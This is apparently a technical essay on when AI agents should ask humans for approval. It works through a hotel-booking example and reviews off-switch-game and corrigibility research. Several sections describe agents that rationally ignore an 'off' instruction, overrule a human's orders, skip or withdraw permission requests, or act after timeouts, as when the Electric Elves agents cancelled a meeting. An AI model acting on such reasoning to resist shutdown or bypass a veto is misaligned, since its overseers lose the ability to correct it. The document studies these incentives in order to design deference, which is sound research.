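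An agent can also wait before asking. Horvitz found that people reading longer messages took longer to be ready for help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them. Waiting in this way makes the question less disruptive but adds to the delay.

LookOut dropped its offer of help if the user didn't answer in time. In the mode that used an animated character, the character asked its question, waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when LookOut estimated that the user was more likely to want help. Dropping the offer did little harm, because the user could still start the service with one click.

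In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California used a system called Electric Elves in its daily work. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how each person had an agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. At first, Friday learned from its user's past answers when to decide alone and when to hand over a decision. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for an answer, and colleagues were left waiting at meetings because a user hadn't replied.

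The developers then added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided for itself. This worked better at first, but it led to serious mistakes when Friday ran around the clock. After one timeout, an agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another, Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. In a mistake unrelated to the time limit, one agent delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time, because it had learned a rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else.

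Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. Their model uses the quality of the user's decision and of the agent's, the probability of a reply at each moment, and the cost of leaving the decision unmade. The agent should eventually take a decision back if the expected cost of leaving it with the user ever exceeds the difference in quality between the two decisions. In the hotel example, that difference is Rob's 8. If the chance of a reply stays constant and the costs do not accelerate, the agent should leave the decision with the user indefinitely, as Rob did.

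In Electric Elves the costs did accelerate, because a room full of people becomes more impatient with every minute. Users took five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to say whether they would give a presentation. With wait costs that grow exponentially, the model gave these expected utilities:

| Situation | Agent decides alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then take the decision back |
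|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user out of the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user out of the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The huge losses come from the assumption of exponential growth and aren't estimates of real damage. The ranking of the strategies is more informative. Asking the user and later taking the decision back was much better than deciding alone when the user was likely to answer in time, but no better when the meeting was large and the user was away.

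The redesigned agents could also delay the deadline, for example by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes while they waited for a reply. This helped most when the chance of a reply was neither very low nor very high, since extra time made little difference if the user was about to answer anyway or would never answer. Rob could do the same by paying the hotel to hold the room. If Alice's reply takes 24 hours, waiting is worth about 5.4, so Rob books without waiting. If he can pay 2 units for a hold that keeps the room at full value for a day, asking is worth 16.

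Between June and December 2000 the system monitored nearly 700 meetings, and Scerri and colleagues report that the redesigned agents never repeated the serious mistakes. The remaining errors were mostly minor, such as handing over a decision a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the ten or so users included the system's developers, and the trial had no controlled comparison. The model also assumed that users always answered correctly. Some users started arriving a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't decide they were late and postpone the meeting.

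Users could also overrule the calculation. For instance, a user could forbid Friday to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting, and the agent then had to plan around that restriction. Such a rule keeps a decision with the human even when the agent estimates that taking it back would be better.

### Searching for the answer

So far, Rob has only waited for an answer, but a real agent could use the time to do other work or look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that lacks one fact it needs to finish a task. For example, the agent may have to choose a supplier without knowing the longest delivery time its manager would accept.

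In each period, the agent can search old records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, but not both. It can also send a question to the human, who is available only in some periods. While the question is pending, the agent can still work or search, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds. There is a penalty for every period of delay, search, question sent and answer given.

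The agent doesn't know whether the fact is in the records at all. Let p be the probability that it is, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, that k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, either because there is nothing to find or because they all missed it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure and about 2% after five, so Rob has less reason to search again after each failure, just as he had less reason to keep waiting as the silence went on.

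Wang and colleagues show that the best policy for an agent with no other work left depends on two thresholds: the number of failed searches after which it should ask, and the number after which it should stop searching while it waits for an answer. In their numerical example, a period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1, a search costs 0.1 and the human is available half the time. A successful search while the question is pending saves the cost of the answer and an average wait of two periods, for a total of 3. Searching is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance of success is above 0.1/3, or 3.3%, so the agent should stop after five failures.

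When the agent asks depends on the cost of interrupting Alice with a phone notification. If this cost is 1.5 or less, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. At a cost of 3 it asks after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six. At 60, it searches for longer before asking than it would after asking, because a successful search can still avoid the interruption.

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask early when it has other useful work to do. Suppose that a single search settles whether the fact is in the records, that there is a 50% chance it is, and that sending a question costs 1, with the other costs as before. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, at an expected total cost of 3.1, compared with 3.3 if it asks first. If it also has one period of work to do, it should ask first, at an expected total cost of 3.55, compared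 with 3.60 if it searches first. This is because the human can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take up the period it needs for the work.

The saving is small, but the probability that the human has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the burden on the human, because an agent that can still search after asking has less reason to delay asking. Judging an agent only by how rarely it asks would therefore be a mistake.

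### One person, many agents

If several agents share one person, each question also delays the others. Wang and colleagues show that no system of fixed priority scores for tasks can always identify which question the human should answer first. In their example, task A is urgent and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in the records, while task B is less urgent and its agent has only a 10% chance. If these are the only two tasks, the human should answer A first. But if there is also a task C, which only the human can resolve, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting, so the human should answer B while A's agent searches.

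Finding the best plan becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. It finds exact solutions for each task alone and for each pair of tasks, then adds up the cost of each task and the extra cost that each pair incurs by sharing the human. For example, suppose two agents can only wait, the human is available half the time, and each period of delay costs 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so the pair's extra cost is 2.

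In tests on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, this method's costs were on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above in the worst case. Its costs were 18% below those of a rule that always asks about the most urgent task, 31% below those of asking in random order, and 29% below those of searching once and then asking.

Most of this improvement comes from choosing well for each task separately. A policy that did this but ignored the other tasks was only about 1% worse on average, though the advantage of coordinating across tasks grew with their number and reached 12% with 48 tasks. The method also needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the human is available. With wrong estimates, its results were on average less than 1% worse than the optimum, but in some cases they were about 10% worse.

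In a smaller test, language-model agents chose suppliers using documents that Wang and colleagues had written for it, and a script played the human. The agents made no errors, so any difference in cost came from the timing of searches and questions. When the human was available a quarter of the time and search costs were high, coordination reduced the total cost by 11% on average compared with the policy that ignores other tasks. This estimate is rough because each setting had only ten cases and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, but it is close to the 9% that the model had predicted.

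### Facts and permission

In Wang and colleagues' model, the agent asks the human for a missing detail, not for permission, and completes the task once it has the answer. No one approves or stops the result. The agent can't act on a guess, so the model has no equivalent of acting directly. The results show how to use a person's attention well, but not that an agent would respect a veto.

The difference between asking for information and asking for permission matters most when an agent withdraws a question. If Rob finds Alice's preferred check-in time in an old email, he has no reason to keep asking her for it. But if he is waiting for permission and finds an email that suggests she would approve, withdrawing the request removes her chance to say no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this risk in an agent with a second source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the warning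 and concludes that deference depends on both the information available to an agent and its calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

Cost and delay strengthen this incentive. If a rational Alice answers immediately and at no cost, waiting is worth 18, and no other source of information about U could do better. If her answer takes four and a half hours, waiting is worth 14.4. Rob can also search her old messages immediately at a cost of 1, with a 50% chance of learning what she would say. Searching first and asking only if the search fails is worth 15.2, so Rob searches, and half the time he never asks Alice.

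In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, the agent may reason better and process data faster than the human, but it knows less about U. Each successful search narrows that gap and so weakens the agent's reason to defer. This is harmless only if the search result is right. Wang and colleagues assume it always is and name outdated records as a problem for future work. If more than about 6% of the messages Rob finds are misleading, he would do better to skip the search and wait for Alice. But if he wrongly trusts them, he will act without giving her a chance to correct him. A designer could let agents withdraw questions of fact but not requests for permission. Rob would then have to send Alice whatever he finds along with his request and accept the delay.

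## What happens when approval is needed again and again?

Rob will usually make more than one booking for Alice. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (CIRL is the older name for assistance games), Freedman and Gleave (2022) asked whether the off-switch result holds when an agent needs approval many times. The post relaxes three assumptions in turn: that the game lasts one round, that the human judges correctly, and that her answers are free. In each case, the agent that serves the human best no longer always defers. The post offers a repair for each of the first two cases, but the repair for human error raises the problem of cost.

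### A game played with whole plans

In Freedman and Gleave's version of the game, the agent has several possible actions and can skip a round without switching off. In the original game, the human's refusal was final. Here, the agent can still act, skip or switch off after hearing the human's reply, so "off" is an instruction that a corrigible agent chooses to follow.

The agent then chooses among conditional plans, which specify what it will do after each possible reply, instead of single actions. For example, Rob could plan to propose a hotel, book it if Alice agrees, and otherwise propose a cheaper one. He can carry out a plan straight away or put the whole plan to Alice first. A plan's value is its total reward, averaged over the replies Alice might give. Since a plan can run for many rounds, a game of 100 rounds becomes a single choice among very long plans. The agent again faces the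 original question of whether it does better to propose its plan or go ahead with it.

### Why an agent told to switch off might stay on

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and each round action a is worth −1 and action b is worth +1. The agent knows neither value. It proposes a, and the human replies "off". In a one-round game the agent would switch off, because the reply proves that a is worth no more than 0. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip the rest of this round and propose b in the next. If it thinks b is equally likely to be worth −1 or +1, staying on has an expected value of 49.5, because it has a 50% chance of getting approval and earning 99. Switching off is worth 0. If making proposals doesn't reduce the payoff, even a one-in-a-million chance that b is good gives the agent a reason to ignore the instruction. If proposing b reduced the payoff by 1, the agent would still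 stay on while more than two rounds remained.

In the example, this disobedience doesn't harm the human. She shares the agent's payoff, so she wants b done too, and she said "off" only because she had no other way to reject a. Both players do best if the agent takes "off" to mean "not that one", but then she has no way to tell the agent to stop when she really wants it to.

A switch that the agent could not ignore could instead discourage it from asking for approval. Suppose Rob's service ended for good if Alice refused the hotel, and his later work would be worth F to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 + F. Asking is worth 18 + 0.6F, because there is a 40% chance that Alice refuses and loses his later work. Once F exceeds 20, booking without asking is worth more. This assumes that Alice refuses every bad hotel. If she takes his later work into account, she will accept some bad hotels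 to keep him, and once F is above 40 she approves even the worst one, so he learns nothing from her answer.

Freedman and Gleave repair the game by adding a third human reply, "wait", which tells the agent to drop this proposal but stay on. This differs from the agent's own option of waiting for approval. A human who knows that b is worthwhile answers "wait" to a, and the agent proposes b next. If she says "off" when she could have said "wait", the agent can infer that no other action is worth more than 0, so it has no reason to stay on. For the Rob with the binding switch, the third reply makes asking worth 18 + F, which restores the original advantage of 8.

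The repair requires Alice to know a lot. In the one-round game, she needs to know whether one hotel is worth having. To choose correctly between "wait" and "off", she has to know whether anything Rob might do in the remaining rounds is worth having, including things he has not yet proposed. Rob also has to believe that she knows. If he sees a 1% chance that she has overlooked b, staying on to propose it is worth about 1 to him, and he ignores "off" again. Alice could say "wait" whenever she is in doubt, since a needless "wait" leads only to a few more questions and a mistaken "off" can lose 99. But then she would hardly ever say "off".

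The incentive to stay on isn't limited to assistance games. In the discussion under *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a contributor to earlier work on the benefits of these games said that optimal policies would also tend to avoid shutdown under reward learning, where a system first learns a reward function and then maximises it.

### Long plans are hard to judge

A plan that runs for 100 rounds is much harder to assess than a single booking. Freedman and Gleave claim that human errors grow with the length and complexity of the plan. They imagine a human who approves a worthwhile plan 90% of the time and mistakenly says "off" the other 10%. An agent that knows about such errors may sometimes do better by overruling the human.

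In the hotel example, if Alice's verdict is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob stops asking once ε passes 31%. Suppose she misjudges each step of a plan 1% of the time, and one misjudged step makes her verdict on the whole plan wrong. With the hotel's stakes, Rob stops asking when the plan reaches 37 steps. The more confident Rob, who thinks U lies between −10 and +90, stops at two steps.

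If Rob wrongly believed that Alice never makes mistakes, he would keep deferring to her, but he would learn the wrong things from her. If she approves action a by mistake in the first round and he takes this as proof that it is good, he may repeat it in all 100 rounds and lose her 100 in total.

The proposed fix is for the human, Alice, to approve only plans under which the agent proposes every simple action before taking it. She can check for this feature by reading the plan, without predicting where it will lead, and afterwards she has to judge only one simple action at a time.

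A reader of the post doubted that people can safely judge small actions. If a capable AI asked them to approve the individual bits it sent over the internet, they would not understand the consequences as well as it did. Freedman shared the concern and added that nobody knows in general how to pick the right scale. "Make paperclips" seems a natural unit to a person, but a designer could split it into bending each piece of wire or treat it as part of running a factory. The reader also thought the post overemphasized human rationality. In their view, human errors do little damage if the agent knows exactly what form they take, and the serious failures come from an agent with a wrong model of those errors or of what people might value.

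Small steps also fit badly with the third reply. The choice between "wait" and "off" depends on everything the agent might do later, and small steps were supposed to spare the human that kind of long-range judgement.

### Small steps multiply the requests

If the agent proposes every action, the number of requests grows in proportion to the task's length. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but they consider it practically useless. They conclude that an optimal agent will probably reject plans that constantly ask for feedback, and so will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to stop it. Gleave wrote in the discussion that he would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain,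 so long as its uncertainty is calibrated.

Suppose Rob splits the hotel booking into 100 small steps, and each request for approval costs Alice 0.1. If the final price, which is what she might object to, appears only on the last page, she answers all 100 requests whether or not she wants the hotel. The requests cost her 10 in total, but her approval adds only 8 to the 10 Rob gets by booking without asking. Asking at every step is therefore worth 8 overall, so Rob would do better not to ask at all. He does best to ask only about the final price, which is worth 17.9.

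This solution works only if Rob knows which step matters and Alice can judge that step on its own. Suppose instead that she has to follow the booking as it goes along. If she sees it only as a whole, she judges it wrongly 30% of the time, and splitting it into k parts divides that chance by k. If she again answers every request, asking is worth 18 − 7.8/k − 0.1k.

| Number of requests | Loss from Alice's errors | Cost of the requests | Value of asking |
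|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 15.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 3 | 14.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 7.9 |

Asking Alice to approve the whole plan at once is barely better than booking without asking, because she makes so many errors. Asking her to approve every step is worse than not asking, because it takes so much of her time. More requests reduce her errors but take more of her time, and a compromise of about nine requests is far better than either extreme. If each request cost 3, however, no number of requests would be worth as much as booking without asking.

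### What the cost argument needs

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* contains worked examples and informal arguments but no new theorem. The 100-round example is sound if the human says "off" to every bad proposal, but the post assumes this rule rather than deriving it from her interests. The claim that people's errors grow is plausible, but the post gives no data for it. On cost, Freedman and Gleave say only that the best agent will "probably" skip some requests.

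Freedman and Gleave therefore prove less about cost than Garber and colleagues say they do. For one round, the missing result follows from the rule for a fixed asking cost, under which any cost above zero removes the guarantee that the agent will ask.

Asking can remain worthwhile over many rounds, because its benefits may grow as fast as its total cost. Suppose Rob makes 100 separate bookings, a refusal affects only the booking in question, and Rob learns nothing about the others from Alice's answer about one. At a cost of 5 per request, asking every time costs 500 in total but prevents losses of 800 on average. Rob should ask all 100 times, and he should do the same for 1,000 bookings.

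Proving the argument's conclusion requires an assumption about how the rounds are related. One option is to assume that all the steps belong to a single task, so that the human's vetoes can save at most V in total. Suppose an agent makes N requests at a cost of c each, and the human answers them all. If Nc exceeds V, the agent does worse than one that never asks. In the hotel example, where V is 8 and c is 0.1, this happens with more than 80 requests. The conclusion also follows if answers carry over from one round to the next. If all 100 bookings have the same value to Alice and she judges correctly, Rob learns from her first answer whether to make them all. If asking has any cost, he should not ask again.

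A later proposal, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to avoid the trade-off and claims guarantees for off-switch games with many steps in which neither side sees everything. It gives the agent five separate objectives instead of relying on uncertainty about a single shared utility. The objectives include deference, keeping the switch accessible and doing the task, and they are weighted so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. If asking counted as deference and Alice's time counted only toward the task, the agent would keep asking however long she spent answering, and it might behave like the robot that asks about every mug.

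### One answer can settle many decisions

When an answer also applies to later decisions, an agent has more reason to ask the first time and less reason to ask again. At a cost of 12, Rob should not ask about a single booking. If he has ten similar bookings to make and Alice's answer applies to all of them, booking without asking is worth 100, while asking once is worth 10 × 18 − 12 = 168. Before subtracting the cost of asking, an answer that applies to n bookings is worth n times Δ, so even two bookings would justify asking. Asking can be worthwhile even if the answer is unlikely to carry over. If it has only a 10% chance of applying to each of the nine later bookings and otherwise tells Rob nothing about them, it is still worth 15.2, which exceeds the cost of 12.

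Repetition also restores some protection against mistaken beliefs. If asking costs 5, the Rob who wrongly thinks that U lies between −10 and +90 would not ask about a single booking. But if he expects to make 20, he values Alice's answer at 10 instead of 0.5, so he asks. If Alice would hate the hotel, she can then tell him before he books it.

If Rob is going to ask, he should ask before the first booking, because the answer can improve only the bookings he has yet to make. The answer is worth 80 with ten bookings left and 16 with two left. With one left it is worth 8, which is less than the cost of 12.

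In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) apply this reasoning to a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options. It can observe what a choice earned only at a fixed cost, and only after acting, so nobody can veto the action. The best strategy is to observe the results for a number of rounds and then stop altogether. A learner that skips an observation enters the next round knowing nothing more and with less time to use what it might find out, so observing is even less worthwhile than before.

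How long the learner should keep making costly observations depends on how similar the options are. Leaving out constant factors, it needs about 1/g² observations to tell apart two options whose average payoffs differ by g, at a total cost of c/g². If it doesn't make these observations, it may lose g in each of n rounds, or gn in total. The hardest case is when these two losses are equal, at g = (c/n)^(1/3), and the total loss is then about c^(1/3)n^(2/3). When observations are free, the worst-case loss grows only with the square root of n, because the learner loses only g each time it observes the worse of two similar options.

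In this hardest case, the learner requests about (n/c)^(2/3) observations over n rounds, where c is the cost of each observation. If c is 1, that is 100 observations in 1,000 rounds and 10,000 in a million. The learner requests more observations in a longer job, but the share of rounds with a request falls from 10% to 1%.

A learner can reuse less of what it has learned when situations differ. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, a 2025 paper, considers a learner that must learn about d unrelated kinds of situation separately. The part of its worst-case loss due to paid observations grows at least as fast as the cube root of d, so this lower bound is twice as high for eight kinds of situation as for one.

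### Why looking one answer ahead is not enough

An agent that values each answer separately tends to stop asking too soon. Krueger and colleagues point out that one more observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so an agent that looks only one step ahead may give that observation no value.

In this example, the more confident Rob has several identical bookings to make, and each answer from Alice has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. He can overrule her, as in Freedman and Gleave's game. After one refusal, he would still expect each booking to be worth about 11. After two, he would expect each to be worth −3.8 and would give up the plan. The first answer cannot change his decision by itself, so a short-sighted Rob would never pay for it. However, if each answer costs 1 and he has at least four bookings to make, it is worth asking once, and then again if she refuses.

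Krueger and colleagues' own method estimates how many consecutive observations would change which option the learner prefers. The learner makes another observation if that many would cost less than a set multiple of what it expects to lose by committing to the option it currently prefers. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with costs of 2 and 50, this method never quite beat the alternatives, but the change in cost affected it less.

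They also note that some situations, like the opening position in chess, arise whatever the learner does, so asking for information about the value of reaching them is pointless. Many of the small steps in a booking are similar. If Rob has to open the same website to book any room, Alice's opinion of that step can't help him choose a room.

The advice to stop asking altogether holds only if the payoffs stay the same, as Krueger and colleagues assume. Suppose that before each opportunity to book, there is a 5% chance that Alice's tastes change, in which case Rob is as unsure as he was at the start. If asking costs 1, he should ask again no later than the third opportunity after a "yes" and no later than the second after a "no". He should ask sooner after a "no" because, on average, Alice loses more if he skips a hotel she would now like than if he books one she would now refuse.

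### When one mistake can be final

Krueger and colleagues' learner loses one round's payoff when it makes a bad choice, and can carry on afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether an agent can ask less often over time if some mistakes are irreparable. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs over all rounds. Small risks compound quickly, so an agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each round has less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000.

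Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. They prove that even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent gets no answer about most of them. The agent has to guess in those regions, and it guesses wrong often enough that the small risks add up to a near-certainty.

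The agent can safely ask less and less if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that mostly follows its current estimate of that policy and occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks when it is about to take an action in a situation too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. As the number of rounds grows, both its rate of asking and its total extra risk compared with the mentor approach zero.

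The guaranteed reduction in the mentor's work may take a very long time to become large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proven upper limit on the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks the mentor a question is T^(−1/(4f+2)) after T rounds, where f is the number of features that describe a situation. After a million rounds, the limit is 10% with one feature but 72% with ten. The algorithm may ask less often than this, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

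Plaut and colleagues count Rob's questions but don't assign them a cost, so their theorem doesn't determine when asking is worthwhile. It does suggest that he shouldn't base that decision on how many times Alice has already said yes. After hundreds of approvals on familiar booking sites, he could reasonably stop asking about those sites, but he would still need to ask about an unfamiliar one that might be a fraud.

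## What if a quick answer is a poor one?

So far, a slow answer has only been a drawback, because it takes up Alice's time or lets the booking lose value. But Alice may be slow because she is reading the cancellation terms. If Rob presses her to answer faster, she will probably make more mistakes, so he has to consider both how long an answer takes and how accurate it is.

Suppose Rob could add breakfast to Alice's booking. There is an 80% chance that this is worth 1 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −2. Adding it without asking is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If Alice judges correctly with probability q and answering costs her c, asking is worth

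0.8q − 0.4(1 − q) − c = 1.2q − 0.4 − c

Even a free answer is worth having only if q is above two thirds. Suppose Alice can either answer at a glance, at a cost of 0.02, and be right 75% of the time, or check her schedule first, at a cost of 0.30, and be right 95% of the time.

| Stakes | Act without asking | Quick answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast (1 or −2) | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
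| Ten times larger (10 or −20) | 4 | 4.98 | 7.10 |

For breakfast, the quick answer is slightly better, because the careful answer's extra accuracy is worth 0.24 and its extra cost is 0.28. The value of that accuracy grows in proportion to the stakes, while the extra cost stays the same, so careful review is better once the stakes are more than about a sixth larger than in the breakfast case. With ten times as much at stake, it is much better.

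This depends on the cost being fixed. If the careful answer is free but arrives late, the action loses a share of its value during the delay, so the loss also grows with the stakes. The careful answer is then better only if at least 68% of the value is left when it arrives, whether Rob is buying a breakfast or a car. At a loss of 5% an hour, Alice has 7.8 hours to give her careful answer.

Alice can also choose how long to think. Suppose her chance of error starts at 50% and halves with every minute, and each minute reduces the payoff by 0.05. She should spend about 3.1 minutes on breakfast and 6.4 minutes on a decision with ten times the stakes. The increase is modest because each extra minute halves the remaining chance of error. Rob should not ask at all if the stakes are below about 40% of breakfast's. The best review at that threshold still takes 1.7 minutes, so Rob should ask only about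 decisions that warrant at least that much of Alice's time.

### Errors that depend on the stakes

In the breakfast example, Alice is equally likely to be wrong whatever is at stake. The noisy human in *The Off-Switch Game* makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she approves an action of value U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

The error parameter β has the same units as U. The human approves a worthless action half the time, an action worth β 73% of the time, and an action worth 5β more than 99% of the time. She is equally likely to refuse an action that does the same amount of harm. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her chance of approving any given action approaches 50%. The paper does not link β to time, but hurrying someone would plausibly raise β.

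The second theorem in the paper gives the incentive to wait for an agent with a bell-shaped belief, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. For a bell-shaped belief, integration by parts turns this into μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of the approval curve. Subtracting the value of the agent's next best option, which is μ or 0, gives

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C)

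C is the event that the human corrects the agent by refusing an action it would have taken or approving one it would have dropped. The first term is the benefit of the human's judgement. The slope in this term measures how much more likely she is to approve an action when the action is slightly better, and the variance σ² appears because good judgement matters more when the possible values are further apart. The second term, as for a rational human, is the value that would be lost if she made those corrections at random.

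For the logistic rule, the slope is π(1 − π)/β. It is small if the human answers almost at random or gives nearly the same answer to everything. If μ is zero, the second term disappears and the agent waits for any human whose approval depends even slightly on U. An agent with a firm opinion and little uncertainty needs a much better judge. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler can't assess its driving.

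In the original hotel example, Rob's belief is spread evenly between −40 and +60. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, but averaging over that range gives these figures.

| Error parameter β | Chance that Alice is right about a hotel worth 20 or −20 | Value of asking | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18 | 8 |
| 10 | 88% | 16.5 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 73% | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| 40 | 62% | 10.3 | 0.3 |

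Rob stops asking when β passes about 43. The more confident Rob, who thinks U lies between −10 and +90, stops at about 6.6. For the first Rob, after subtracting the cost of the look, asking is worth 12.7 if a quick look costs 1 and gives a β of 20, but only 11.5 if a careful look costs 5 and gives a β of 10.

Under this rule, larger stakes weaken the case for careful review, which is the opposite of the breakfast result. Lowering β from 20 to 10 is worth 2.7 in the hotel example. If every value is ten times larger, the same change is worth only 0.5, because Alice rarely misjudges a hotel when so much is at stake, even in a hurry.

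Which result applies depends on why Alice makes mistakes. The logistic rule is a fair description if she hesitates between two nearly equal options, and a quick answer then does little harm. But if she overlooks a line in the small print, raising the stakes doesn't make it easier to see. Careful review is worth the extra time when the stakes are high and the danger is hard to see. For example, a fraudulent booking site is designed to look genuine, so Alice could miss the fraud at a glance in the cases where she would lose the most.

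### Approving too much and refusing too much

*The Off-Switch Game* uses a bell curve and a logistic rule because they make the mathematics tractable. Wängberg and colleagues set out to drop both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They represent an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite preferences, and they name too little time to process data, as in millisecond stock trading, as one source of error. Their main theorem reduces the agent's choice to five numbers:

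- the probability p that the action is good
- the average gain G if it is good
- the average loss L if it is bad
- the probability r₊ that the human approves a good action
- the probability r₋ that she refuses a bad one

Waiting is then worth

p·r₊·G − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)L

For the original Rob, this is 18r₊ − 8(1 − r₋), and he should ask if it exceeds 10.

The theorem is less general than the paper claims. The formula multiplies the average gain by the average chance of approval, which is exact only if Alice's accuracy does not vary with the size of the gain or loss. When β is 10, she approves 88% of good hotels and refuses 83% of bad ones, so the formula gives 14.6. The correct value is 16.5, because most of her mistakes concern hotels where the gain or loss is small. The formula becomes exact if r₊ is instead defined as the share of the total possible gain that she lets through, and r₋ as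 the share of the total possible loss that she prevents.

Separating the two kinds of error is useful because people in a hurry can default to approving or to refusing. Suppose a hurried Alice approves almost everything, including 99% of good hotels and 90% of bad ones. Asking is worth 10.6 to Rob, so he still asks if the cost of asking is below 0.6. Now suppose she refuses whenever she is unsure, which stops 95% of bad hotels but also half of the good ones. Asking is then worth only 8.6, so Rob books without asking.

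This is awkward for designers, because Alice's caution protects her from Rob's mistakes. If he is wrong about her tastes and U actually lies between −60 and +40, asking her yields 3.1 on average when she is cautious and −8.3 when she approves almost everything. Like the rule of dropping an action when nobody answers, telling her to refuse when in doubt works best if an optimistic agent cannot skip asking for approval.

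### When it costs Alice something to be obeyed

An agent might also ask for Alice's view and then overrule it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) reverse the order of play in the off-switch game. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want to maximise the human's payoff, but only she knows her preferences, which stay the same from round to round. The robot can use all her orders so far to estimate what she wants, instead of treating each order as final.

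Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot optimally infers what a human wants from her orders, her average payoff is never lower than with a robot that always obeys. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, total obedience lowers her payoff, because the robot carries out her mistaken orders. For example, suppose Alice chooses between the same two hotels three times, and each hurried answer has an independent 75% chance of being right. The majority of her answers is right 84% of the time, so if she gives two answers for one hotel and then one for the other, Rob would do better to follow the majority than her latest order.

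In the paper's simulations, the robot chose among ten actions with ten features each. As it learned, it earned more than an obedient robot would have and obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were right. With a more erratic human, the robot had more to gain from disobeying in the long run, but it learned more slowly because her orders were weaker evidence of what she wanted. Hurrying Alice would therefore eventually give Rob more reason to overrule her, but it would also make it harder for him to know when he should.

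These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human, an assumption that Milli and colleagues consider almost certainly false in practice. They tested robots whose models left out some of the features the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and sometimes earned less than if they had always obeyed. Suppose Rob thinks Alice cares only about low prices and short distances. She orders a hotel that is more expensive and further away than another because it is quiet. No weighting of price and distance makes that hotel her best choice, so Rob mistakes a sensible order for an error.

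Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. The paper therefore recommends including too many features rather than too few. It also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, which was ten orders in the experiment. For each order, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the action ordered. If the estimate often would have led to a different action, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

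A robot that estimates her preferences by picking those under which her orders are most probable acts the same way even if it is wrong about β. The theoretically optimal robot also relies on its starting beliefs, and a wrong β can change what it does. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

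### When a rational human lacks information

A human can also give a poor answer without an error of judgement, because she does not know what the agent knows. In Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, the human and the agent each see some private facts and then follow the pair of plans with the highest shared payoff. Their file-deletion example showed that an agent may do best to run some code without asking. They point out that this could not happen in the original game, where the human sees everything the agent sees.

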